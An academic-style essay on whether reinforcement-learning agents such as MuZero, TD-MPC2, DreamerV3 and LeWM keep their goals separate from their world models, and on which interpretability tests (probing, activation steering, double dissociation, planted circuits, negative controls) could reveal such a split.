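MuZero, which DeepMind built for board games and Atari video games, runs its model forward before each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three networks:

- Representation: s₀ = rep(o₁, …, o_t)
- Dynamics: r_k, s_k = dyn(s_{k−1}, a_k)
- Prediction: p_k, v_k = pred(s_k)

The representation network turns the observations so far into a latent state s₀. The dynamics network takes a latent state and a possible action, and outputs the next latent state together with the immediate reward. The prediction network outputs a probability for each action, p, and a value, v. All three learn together from the loss

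L = Σ_k [ℓ(u_k, r_k) + ℓ(G_k, v_k) + ℓ(π_k, p_k)] + c‖θ‖²

where k runs from 0 to 5 steps ahead and each ℓ measures an error. The targets are the reward u that the agent received, an estimate G of the return, and the action probabilities π that MuZero's search recommended at that point. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

No term in MuZero's loss compares the latent state with an observation, or with the encoding of a later observation. Suppose every move in the corridor switches a lamp on or off, and the lamp never affects the reward. If DreamerV3's latent state leaves out the lamp, the decoder makes errors and the loss goes up. MuZero's latent state can leave out the lamp without raising its loss. MuZero is trained for value equivalence, which means that the model yields the right values for given policies, whether or not it predicts states correctly. Every signal that shapes its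 latent state therefore depends on the reward.

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures, using 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts from s₀ and goes down the tree, at each point taking the action that maximises

Q(s, a) + C · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average return that earlier simulations found after this action, and P is the probability that the prediction network gave it. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, N(s) is the sum of these counts over all actions at s, and C grows slowly with N(s). The search therefore begins with moves that the policy gives a high probability and shifts towards moves with a high Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the networks compute its latent state, reward, value and action probabilities, and the search uses the results to update the averages along the path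 to that position. After the search, MuZero picks a move with a probability proportional to the number of times the search tried it.

Like the planner, MuZero combines forecasts with an evaluation of outcomes, but it has no separate note of the goal that we could exchange. The goal is implicit in the rewards, values and policy, and one network outputs both the reward and the next latent state. Suppose MuZero has learned the corridor with goal 4, and we change only its reward outputs, so that the reward is at cell 0. From cell 2, a one-move search gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for *right* and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for *left*, because the values of cells 3 and 1 still reflect the old goal. A deeper search could find the new reward, but the old policy would direct most of its early simulations to the right.

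The search also contributes more in some games than in others. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Atari the trained agent still performed well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone. More simulations helped slightly, up to about 100. In Go, longer searches kept improving its play. The forecasts therefore have a substantial role in choosing moves in Go, whereas in Atari the choices depend mostly on the trained policy.

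### TD-MPC2 and LeWM

TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots, has more separate modules. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, use different networks for the encoder, the dynamics, the reward, the value and the policy. All but the policy learn together from a loss that adds up three errors at each step:

L = ‖z′ − sg(enc(s′))‖² + reward error + value error

The first of these is the distance between the predicted next latent state z′ and the encoding of the next observation s′, with a stop-gradient (sg) on the encoding. MuZero has no such term. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, nevertheless puts TD-MPC2 in the same class as MuZero, models trained on "Bellman-relevant statistics only". That description fits TD-MPC2's reward and value errors but not its latent prediction error.

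At every step, TD-MPC2 samples sequences of actions and runs each through the dynamics network. It scores a sequence by its predicted rewards plus the value of the final latent state, then samples new sequences close to the best ones. After several rounds, it carries out only the first action. The policy network only suggests some of the candidate sequences. To give this agent a new goal, we would have to replace both the reward network and the value network, since the value network's estimate of rewards beyond the end of the plan also depends on the old goal.

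Hansen and colleagues also trained a version that performs 80 tasks. This one has a task input, a vector the agent learns for each task, which feeds all five networks, including the encoder and the dynamics. The same scene can therefore have a different latent state under a different task. One reason to allow this is that the tasks involve different robot bodies, and the effect of a motor command depends on the body. But the task vector may then encode information about the body as well as the goal, so an experimenter who changes the vector may change both.

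LeWM has a much cleaner split. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train an encoder and a predictor on recordings of images and actions, without any rewards or tasks. The loss is

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + 0.1 · SIGReg(Z)

where ẑ is the predicted latent state and z is the encoding of the image that actually followed. With the prediction error alone, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every image the same vector. SIGReg prevents this by pushing the latent states Z to spread out like samples from a Gaussian distribution.

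The user supplies the goal only after training, as a picture of the desired outcome, which the encoder turns into a vector z_g. The planner looks for actions that minimise the squared distance ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², where ẑ_H is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan. It samples action sequences at random, keeps the best and samples again around them, while the world model's weights stay fixed.

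Suppose, for simplicity, that the encoder maps each cell of the corridor to its number. From cell 2, the two-move plans come out as follows:

| Plan | Predicted cell | Cost with goal 4 | Cost with goal 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *right, right* | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| *right, left* | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| *left, right* | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| *left, left* | 0 | 16 | 0 |

A new goal picture reverses the ranking and leaves the predictions unchanged, as a new note does for the planner.

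The descriptive and directive parts still share the encoder, which processes both the current image and the goal picture. If the goal picture shows the lamp on and the encoder records the lamp, the agent is penalized for arriving in cell 4 with the lamp off, even if the user doesn't care about the lamp. So what the encoder records helps determine the goal. The goal doesn't affect what the encoder records, because the encoder's training involved no goals.

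LeWM also has no trained policy that could compensate for a poor world model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) suggests that the policy and value networks of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may do this, whereas LeWM can succeed only if its predictions are good enough. *LeWAM* (2026) makes the parts less separate by training a single model both to predict the next latent state and to generate actions.

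The table below compares the main architectures on the four kinds of separation.

| Architecture | Inputs | Modules | Training signals | Roles in choosing an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned, joined input | Separate | Not separate | Not separate | The goal redirects the agent, but there is no forecast |
| Goal-conditioned, two streams | Separate | Separate, unless the streams share layers | Not separate | The goal redirects the agent, but there is no forecast |
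| DreamerV3 | No goal input | World model separate from actor and critic, but it contains the reward predictor | Mixed, with reconstruction contributing most to performance | Not separate; the actor chooses |
| Dreamer 4 | Separate | Partly separate, with a one-way flow of information | Mixed in the second phase | Not separate; the policy network chooses |
| MuZero | No goal input | Not separate; one network outputs the next latent state and the reward | Not separate; all depend on reward | Partly separate, and more so in Go than in Atari |
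| TD-MPC2 | Task input only in the multitask version, where it feeds every network | Separate | Mixed | Largely separate, though the value network keeps the old goal |
| LeWM | Separate | Separate, apart from the shared encoder | Separate | Separate |

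## Whether rewards, values and goal inputs count as directive

Designers who say that an agent keeps its goal apart from its world model usually count the reward predictor, the value function and any goal input as parts of the goal, which assumes that all three are directive. But they train a reward predictor by penalising its mistakes, and a part that can be mistaken looks descriptive. If designers have labelled a part wrongly, an interpretability tool that classifies it differently may be right, so the labels are worth checking before anyone relies on them.

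### Reward predictors

TD-MPC2, which plans by scoring sequences of actions, has a separate network that predicts reward. When a prediction differs from the reward the agent received, the training algorithm changes the prediction, so the prediction has the inventory's direction of fit. The network also produces a number for every state, and a prediction of 0 for cell 1 does not call for any action.

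The directive reading is based on how the planner uses the predictions. The planner follows the plan with the highest total, so predicting a reward at cell 4 sends the agent to cell 4. The designers included the predictor to guide the agent in this way. Replacing it with a new predictor and a matching value network would send the agent somewhere else.

However, a new belief can redirect someone too. If I come to believe that the umbrella is in the car, I walk to the car. In the planner, the preference comes from the rule that selects the highest total. If a programmer changed this rule to select the lowest, the agent would avoid cell 4 while its reward predictor stayed accurate about every cell. This suggests that the predictor describes the rewards, while the agent's aim comes from the selection rule.

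We can test the suggestion by asking whether anything other than the selection rule uses the predictions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes such a use in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, with MuZero as his example. When an agent imagines moving from cell 3 to cell 4, the value drops from 1 to 0. Without a reward prediction, the agent cannot tell whether its values are inconsistent or a reward arrives on that step. A predicted reward of 1 shows that the values are consistent, since 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. A predictor used for such checks has content that is not tied to choosing a plan, much like the belief about the umbrella. It is better to call it a description that the planner uses to select outcomes than a goal.

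### Value functions

A value function also has a standard of accuracy. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* discusses an account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea in which the stored value is an estimate of expected reward. On this account, the prediction error indicates that the estimate is inaccurate, and each update reduces that error.

In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (2021), Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues defend a more directive reading. They argue that the purpose of a reinforcement-learning algorithm is to learn a good policy rather than to describe the world, so the success of its representations is measured by reward, not accuracy. On their account, value estimates represent goals as expected outcomes.

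Both standards apply to the corridor's table, and they can conflict. Suppose we add 10 to every entry. All the entries are now false, but the agent behaves as well as before because the differences between entries haven't changed. The next time it steps from cell 3 into the goal, Q-learning corrects Q(3, *right*) from 11 to 1. The table is now more accurate, but the agent turns left in cell 3 because Q(3, *left*) is still 10.81. The agent behaves well again only after Q-learning has corrected other entries.

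A Q-value resembles the hen's call because it can be inaccurate and leads to action without further inference. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, would resist this comparison for human desires. He argues that a desire represents the adaptive value of an option and can be wrong about it, as a belief can. Desires feed into a calculation of expected value, and only the resulting intention has the direction of fit in which the world is to change, though he makes an exception for the urge to act that accompanies a desire. On this view, the Q-values in the corridor would be descriptive and only the chosen move would be directive. But the hen's call can also be wrong, so a representation can have a standard of correctness and still be directive.

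Whether the table's values are directive should depend on how the agent uses them. If an engineer made a second copy of the table only to display the agent's prospects on a screen, the copy's entries would be purely descriptive. DreamerV3's critic estimates returns but does not run when the agent acts. Its actor learns by a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that such methods are not "value-free", even though they choose actions without using explicit values.

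In DreamerV3, the critic's value estimates affect the actor through training. The estimate for the state at the end of a rollout substitutes for the rewards that would follow, so a higher estimate trains the actor to reach that state. The critic's estimates also serve as the baseline against which returns are compared, and a higher estimate in that use does not train the actor to seek the state. The same output can therefore be directive in one use and descriptive in the other. This counts against calling it pushmi-pullyu in Millikan's strict sense, which requires the descriptive and directive contents to always occur together.

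### Goal inputs

A policy's weights alone do not show whether a goal input g is the agent's aim or a fact about its task. The input seems directive because the user supplies it to direct the agent. However, a lamp could play the same role in a corridor by glowing red when the reward is at cell 4 and blue when it is at cell 0, and the lamp's colour is information. A policy that sees the lamp and a policy that receives g face the same mathematical problem, an ordinary Markov decision process whose state is the pair (s, g), so training could produce the same weights in both.

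The goal input g could count as an aim, because all it does in a simple goal-conditioned agent is determine where the agent goes, and nothing corrects it when the agent fails to get there. But it could also count as information, since the policy learned to follow g only because the reward in training was at g. That correlation explains the policy's past success, so on Millikan's theory it is part of what g describes, and g would be false if a user entered 4 when the reward was at cell 0.

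Editing the goal input cannot by itself show whether it is directive, because new information about the reward would also redirect the agent. A better test would give the agent separate evidence of where the cheese is. Suppose g is 4 but the agent can see the cheese in cell 0, and its training included such conflicts. If it goes to the cheese, it has used g as a guide to where the cheese is. If it goes to cell 4, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have learned that g is more reliable than its view of the corridor.

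Whether a goal input counts as directive also depends on the training method. With hindsight relabelling, g correctly describes the outcome of each episode in the training data. After training, the user supplies g before there is any outcome, which makes g resemble an intention. LeWM's goal picture is a clearer case of a directive, because no correlation between goal pictures and rewards shaped LeWM's weights, and the planner uses the picture only to score predicted outcomes.

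### Reasons and desires

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He adds that systems that search forward using a model of the environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. By this criterion, MuZero can act for reasons, whereas the agent with the Q-table has only minimal agency.

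Butlin's criterion fits well with the practical-inference criterion, because forward search combines forecasts with an evaluation of outcomes. But Butlin's criterion does not require a goal that a builder could remove or replace. MuZero, for example, searches forward even though its goal is spread over its rewards, values and policy. DreamerV3 is a borderline case because it runs its model forward only in training.

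Byrnes describes model-based reinforcement learning in terms of desires. He imagines an agent who starts with no desires and a demon that can edit them. The demon has access to the reward signal and to the agent's judgement of how far she is fulfilling her desires. If she has 10 points of desire for something that brings −5 points of reward, the demon lowers the desire. It understands nothing about the world, so it relies on crude rules, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever she is thinking about at the time. Her desires correspond to the learned values and reward predictions, and the demon to the algorithm that updates them.

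On this picture, the value function has a different direction of fit for the demon than for the agent. The demon treats a desire as mistaken when it doesn't match the reward, whereas the agent uses the desire to determine what to bring about. To her, the reward function is one more thing in the world, which she may or may not care about. Byrnes concludes that an agent that plans ahead is generally trying to do something, but generally not trying to maximise its reward signal.

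His example is a child who learns that eating candy predicts reward, and later learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. Because the idea of candy already predicts the reward, no error remains to correct. The demon stays inactive, and the child does not come to desire the signals.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes adds cases in which people favor their learned values over a reward. Many people avoid an addictive drug that they would find rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and Byrnes describes this as editing their own reward function to agree with their value function. The value function seems to have a directive's direction of fit here, since people change the reward to match it. But addiction lowers reward in the long run, so a value function that assigns the drug a low value may just be an accurate forecast of reward.

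Byrnes also describes a design that separates description from direction within evaluation, and he thinks the brain works this way. Learned "assessment functions" estimate things like the chance that a plan will lead to eating a lot of food. A simpler function then weighs these estimates, adding points for food when the animal is hungry and subtracting them when it is too full. Since hunger can reverse an estimate's effect without changing the estimate, the estimate and the weight work together as the map and the note do.

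### Reward as target or as evidence

In the standard theory, the agent both learns from the reward signal and maximises it, so reward constitutes value. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that no single thing plays both roles in people. If reward is an innate signal from things like food and sex, science and love are only means to more of the signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead the satisfaction of goals we have acquired, it is hard to explain how we acquired them, because learning them already requires something to aim at.

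His alternative treats reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which the mind represents and tries to maximise. Similarly, we use signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the signal. Formally, a parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′). The agent cannot observe θ directly but learns about it from its observations. Ordinary value learning still finds the right values if the reward signal is accurate on average.

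Suppose the basic value of reaching cell 4 is 1 and a noisy sensor reports 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. The value learned for cell 3 settles near 1, whether we take it to be about the sensor's reports or about basic value. Now suppose the sensor jams and reports 5 in cell 0, and the agent finds out. If reward constitutes value, cell 0 is now the best place to be, but if reward is evidence of value, the agent should discount the report, as we discount an optical illusion once we know its cause. Plain Q-learning cannot discount a report, so the builder of such an agent can take its values to be about the reward signal.

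In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, Wentworth and Lorell make a related argument about people. Someone enjoys escamoles, then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgust. He attributes the disgust to a built-in aversion to insects and treats it as weak evidence about his values. One commenter objects that another person could always treat the same reaction as part of their true values, and that no evidence could settle who was right. Wentworth replies that hidden quantities in science can also remain uncertain after all the data are in. Even the speeds of all the particles in a gas leave its temperature uncertain. But that uncertainty is small, whereas people who disagree about whether to live in a machine that provides perfect experiences are far apart.

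If the evidential view is right about an agent, the agent's value estimates have truth conditions and are at least partly descriptive. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes these estimates true. He imagines a man named Kurt who aims at holiness and whose psychology we could fully explain even if nothing is holy.

### Values in the way an agent divides up possibilities

The possibilities an agent distinguishes may also reflect its values. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that part of what humans value lies in their state space, the set of distinctions they use in planning. Her example is Masha, who grew up observing Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or not?" Aronowitz holds that Masha still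 has some of her old values, because they remain in how she divides her options.

The obvious alternative is that such divisions merely reflect values located elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. The designer of a maze-solving robot can fix the reward and then choose the state space c with the highest

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where VOR stands for the value of the representation, U(π_c) is the expected utility of the best plan made with c, and C(c) is the cost of computing with it. The reward and the setting together determine the state space, so the state space adds nothing to what the robot values. Human divisions have other sources. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to do so when something changed direction, which matches a difference in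 how the two languages use verbs of motion.

This finding shows that some of our divisions don't come from reward, but a boundary that comes from grammar isn't really a value. Masha's case requires past values to persist in present divisions, and Aronowitz says she knows of no study that has looked for this.

Something like Masha's situation could arise in a trained network. Suppose MuZero learns the corridor while the lamp has no effect on reward, and its latent state leaves the lamp out. The builder then freezes the representation network and starts rewarding the agent for reaching cell 4 with the lamp on. The latent state still reflects the old reward, but leaving out the lamp only limits which goals the agent can pursue. It does not make the agent prefer the lamp to be off. The way the latent state divides situations therefore has no satisfaction condition and is not directive on Millikan's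 definition.

### States that depend on a goal

The philosopher Julia Haas holds that the mind represents facts and also represents them as better or worse. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) make the more radical proposal that the descriptive and directive aspects of a world model arise together from a goal. They draw on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who argued that we group different objects under a concept such as "cup" because they serve the same purpose.

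Their formal definition starts from experiences, which are sequences of observations and actions, h = o₁, a₁, …, o_n, a_n. H is the set of all finite experiences, and Δ(H) is the set of probability distributions over them. A goal g is a preference relation on these distributions, where A ≽_g B means that A is at least as desirable as B. If B is also at least as desirable as A, the two are equivalent, written A ~_g B. The goal-dependent states, or telic states, are the classes of equivalent distributions:

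S_g = Δ(H) / ~_g

For someone who only wants to walk to the park, all routes there belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form a separate state. A policy π belongs to a telic state by way of the experiences it produces, whose probabilities are

P_π(h) = ∏_i e(o_i | o₁, a₁, …, a_{i−1}) · π(a_i | o₁, a₁, …, o_i)

Here e gives the probability of each observation, given what has happened so far. Learning means changing the policy so that P_π moves closer to a desirable telic state.

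Suppose the goal in the corridor ranks distributions by the probability of reaching cell 4. From cell 2, walking straight there and taking a detour through cell 1 belong to the same telic state, while walking to cell 0 and staying there belongs to another. If the goal also includes arriving within two moves, the direct walk and the detour belong to different telic states.

If agents normally represent the world this way, a clean split between world model and goal is unusual and results from engineering. Among the reference cases, MuZero comes closest to the proposal, since reward shapes its whole latent state.

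The definition still leaves room for a split between descriptive and directive representations. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, e, and set aside how it acquires one. Without e, the agent could not work out which policies lead to the park, so the theory relies on a description that does not depend on the goal. The telic states also record only which differences between distributions matter, so the agent still needs the ranking to know which side of a difference to prefer. An agent that wants to avoid cell 4 ranks the distributions in the opposite order from one that wants to reach it, but both orders produce the same classes.

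There is also a technical problem with how Amir and colleagues allow for noise. They treat two distributions as equivalent when their probabilities of a desired outcome differ by at most ε. If ε = 0.1, a policy with a 60% success rate is equivalent both to one with a 50% rate and to one with a 70% rate, but those two are not equivalent to each other. The relation therefore does not sort distributions into the separate classes that the definition of S_g requires. Fixed bands of probability would avoid this, but they would separate some policies that are almost equally good.

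Behavioural evidence is limited so far. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) studied rats that smelled an odour and then chose between two wells of sugar water. They fitted a goal to each rat's choices, with weights for larger amounts, shorter delays and a preferred side. The weights on amount and delay were significantly larger than those fitted to simulated random choices, and in the one rat shown, reaction times correlated with telic state. A fitted goal can therefore help to explain behaviour, but random choice is an easy baseline to beat. A comparison with a model that keeps states and rewards separate would be more informative.

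Amir and colleagues also predict that brain regions usually thought to encode either states or values will turn out to encode both jointly. The corresponding test in an artificial agent is to change its goal, let it learn, and check whether its latent states regroup. LeWM's latent states cannot regroup because its weights stay fixed.

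## What it takes to recover a known split

LeWM's design shows where its world model ends and its goal begins. Suppose a researcher who has only the trained agent reports that she has found both. Her report could meet any of four standards, each stricter than the one before:

- Decoding: a probe can read the quantity from the agent's activations.
- Control: editing the activations that carry the quantity changes what the agent does.
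- Double dissociation: editing the goal leaves the agent's predictions about the world intact, and editing the world model leaves the goal intact.
- Recombination: the goal and the world model work together correctly even in pairings that never occurred in training.

### Swapping the goal and reversing the buttons

Suppose the corridor agent moves by pressing one of two buttons. The right button normally moves it right and the left button moves it left, but when a red light is on, they do the opposite. The agent has learned what the light means. The researcher puts it in cell 2 and varies the goal and the light independently. Four features that she might find would behave as follows:

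| Feature | Goal 4, normal buttons | Goal 0, normal buttons | Goal 4, reversed buttons | Goal 0, reversed buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The right button moves me right" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "The goal is cell 4" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Press the right button" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Value of the current cell | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The descriptive feature changes only when the researcher reverses the buttons, and the directive feature changes only when she changes the goal. "Press the right button" flips if she does either and stays the same if she does both. If she never reversed the buttons, it would match "the goal is cell 4" in every run, and a probe for the goal could score perfectly by detecting which button the agent was about to press.

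*Increased Firing Irregularity as an Emergent Property of Neural-State Transition* describes a neuroscience experiment with a similar design, in which monkeys moved a cursor through a maze by twisting their forearms. The experimenters changed which arm movement produced which cursor movement after each block of 48 trials, which let them separate brain activity related to the arm from activity related to the cursor.

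The corridor experiment needs a few additions. A feature that only records the red light would also follow the buttons, so the researcher should train the agent with a second signal, such as a tone, that means the same thing. A "go right" feature follows the goal as long as the agent is in cell 2. But if the goal is at cell 2, the feature is active when the agent is in cell 1 and inactive when it is in cell 3.

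The value of the cell does not change, because both goals are two moves away. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) describes a similar case on a line of integers, where a representation of the distance to the goal is enough to compute the value but does not distinguish between goals that require opposite moves. To detect a value feature, the researcher could start the agent in cell 1, which is closer to one goal than to the other.

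The same design helps to interpret edits. An agent that starts with goal 4 and normal buttons should press the left button if the researcher either changes its goal to cell 0 or reverses its belief about the buttons. To tell these edits apart, she has to look at the agent's predictions. After the goal edit, it should still predict that the right button leads to cell 3. After the belief edit, it should predict that the right button leads to cell 1, and its plan should still end in cell 4.

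### Information that the agent doesn't use

A network can carry information that does not affect its choices. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small policy to cross a grid by either an upper or a lower route. They then tried to steer it to the upper route by adding to its activations the difference between their averages on upper-route and lower-route runs. The policy took the upper route with probability 0.43 before steering and 0.41 after. Another method trains a classifier to recognise the two routes from the activations, then pushes the activations towards the preferred class. With this method, the probability was still only 0.45.

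The activations differed between the routes only after the policy had chosen one. This policy has no memory, so its activations at the fork are the same whichever way it goes next. The steering vector therefore encoded the route the agent had already taken and had little influence on which route it chose. Poupart and colleagues' own method computes which change in the activations would make the preferred actions more likely, and it raised the probability to 0.82.

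### Changing a state or pushing towards an answer

An edit may change behaviour without changing the quantity the researcher meant to change. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests for this in language models.

They first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and to write down the state after each move. Each state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the model's activations at one step to flip this bit and left the written text unchanged. If the edit changes the state, the model should apply the next move to the flipped bit. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% when they edited random directions.

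When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's prediction changed to match, which is evidence that the edit had not just pushed the model towards a particular answer. They also inserted activations from runs in which a different move followed the flipped state and led to a different result. The model's prediction fit the current move in 80% and 90% of cases, and matched the old result in the rest. The main findings also held in a second model, Mistral-7B.

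Two comparison models show that a probe can decode a variable from a model even when editing that variable does not control the model's predictions. One model had no training on the task, and the other was trained only on final answers. A probe could read the hidden bit perfectly in both, because the bit was written in the text, but the edit left their predictions of the next state at chance.

Shih and colleagues then examined ordinary steering in two other models. Qwen2.5-7B had to change verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate from English to Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples and a query. In a shuffled version, the examples had the wrong answers, so the task was unclear. To get the steering vector, they used prompts with correct answers and averaged the output of selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens).

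The table shows how far each intervention moved the model towards the right answer on 64 shuffled prompts. The reference intervention replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, chosen layer and all later layers | 100% | 100% |
| Activation from the correct prompt, chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
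| Steering vector at working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Vector for another task at working strength | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction at working strength | 18% | −32% |

At the strengths where steering worked, the vectors were 77 and 26 times the size of the typical difference between the correct and shuffled prompts. Steering therefore did not work by recreating the model's normal activation at that layer. In Qwen, the effect was also not specific to the task, since another task's vector worked slightly better.

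These experiments covered one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. The activation from the correct prompt may have failed at a single layer because the model also stores the task at earlier tokens or in other layers. The results show that successful steering is weak evidence that a natural representation has changed, though steering may still change one in some cases.

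Reversing the buttons can test a steering vector that makes the corridor agent move left. If the vector changes the goal to cell 0, the agent should press the right button, which now moves it left. If the vector only promotes pressing the left button, the agent will press that button and move right.

### Editing one part and sparing the other

The idea of a double dissociation comes from neuroscience, where damage to one brain region impairs one function and spares a second, while damage to another region does the reverse. Whether a researcher finds one in a network depends on how she divides up the activations. Let g be +1 for goal 4 and −1 for goal 0, and let b be +1 for normal buttons and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose two neurons have the activations

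n₁ = g + b and n₂ = g − b

Switching off either neuron damages the information about both the goal and the buttons. But (n₁ + n₂)/2 equals g and (n₁ − n₂)/2 equals b, so a researcher who edits along these combinations can change one without changing the other.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this pattern in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology. They compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They measured how selectively removing each task's part of the activations impaired that task. In one type of network, the index of double dissociation was 0.00 when the parts were sets of neurons. It rose to 0.37 when they allowed a rotation of the activation space before dividing it into parts, and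 to 0.47 when they allowed a more general linear map. Failing to find a split among single neurons is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

However, searching more flexibly makes it easier to find a split that isn't there. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that some mapping between a network and an algorithm always exists. In its experiments, flexible non-linear mappings could match networks to algorithms for tasks the networks could not perform.

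### Pairings held out of training

A network can pass a double dissociation and still combine its parts wrongly. Suppose training covers every combination except goal 0 with reversed buttons, and the agent learns to press the right button when

g + b − 1 > 0

The sum is 1 for goal 4 with normal buttons, so the agent presses right. It is −1 when only the goal or only the buttons have changed, so the agent presses left, which is also correct. When both have changed, the combination missing from training, the sum is −3 and the agent presses left when it should press right. The correct rule depends on the product gb, which is +1 there.

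This agent might store g and b separately and predict accurately what the buttons do, and it could be possible to edit either g or b without affecting the other. Only the missing combination shows that its way of choosing actions doesn't generalize. The planner passes this test because it works out where each button leads and compares the result with the goal.

Shih and colleagues' test of the hidden bit has the right form, but it probably did not include new pairings. Eight states and four moves make only 32 pairings, and the 3,782 training sequences almost certainly included them all. The test also used a state and a move, and neither is a goal.

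### Agents with no split to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because their standard analysis did not correct for the number of statistical tests, it found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since probes, methods for finding circuits and other tools have all given plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple probe used the activations of an untrained language model to predict better than chance whether a film review was positive.

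A random network can still pass on much of its input, which is often all a probe needs. If the corridor agent receives its goal as an input, a probe may find the goal as easily with random weights as with trained ones. A test of an interpretability tool therefore needs negative controls, cases in which the tool should find nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising all the weights or only one block's, shuffling the labels, and using partly trained copies of the network.

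Random networks don't act competently, so a tool might separate them from trained agents without being able to detect a split. A competent agent with no split would be a harder control. For example, an outside program could work out the correct button and give the agent only the instruction to press it. This agent would act perfectly in all four conditions of the crossed experiment. But if the conditions are equally common, the instruction carries no information about the goal alone or the buttons alone, so a tool that reports a separate goal inside this agent is wrong.

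A fused policy is a less certain control, because training may have produced a split that nobody planned.

### Networks with planted structure

Most tests of interpretability tools on networks of known structure use transformers that carry out small programs or process language, not agents with goals. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer weights, so researchers can test their tools on a network they fully understand. But most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero, which makes them poor stand-ins for trained networks. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 86 small transformers trained to carry out known circuits, which are sets of components and connections that perform particular computations.

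Gupta and colleagues' training method applies activation patching to both the program and the network, and penalises any difference in their outputs. With the ordinary version, the planned components behaved correctly, but components outside the circuit still affected the output. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also patching activations outside the circuit and penalising any change in the output. Setting those activations to zero still had an effect, though replacing them with averages did not. Builders of reference cases face the same problem, since an agent may not use its parts as its design suggests.

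Gupta and colleagues then compared methods for finding circuits. The best were ACDC, which removes connections and checks how the output changes, and a method that estimates these effects from gradients. A simpler gradient method did poorly.

Such methods usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it preserves the network's output when the researcher replaces all signals from outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size. On four language-model tasks, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well had the higher faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. In some InterpBench models, worse circuits scored higher than the planted one. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the replaced signals, which put the circuit in an unfamiliar context. Restoring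 some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. However, their measure of which circuit was better also relied on replaced signals, so it does not independently show which circuit is correct.

A tool that doesn't return exactly the planted circuit may also still be right, because that circuit may not be the only correct answer. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports a test on 11 models in which researchers had planted a hidden behaviour. Removing the planted components always removed the behaviour, but keeping only those components reproduced it in just two models. A subset of them was enough in all 11, because some of the other planted components suppressed the behaviour once the non-planted ones were gone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds different circuits for copying a sequence, depending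 on how common the tokens are, although the connections that most of these circuits share account for nearly all of the copying.

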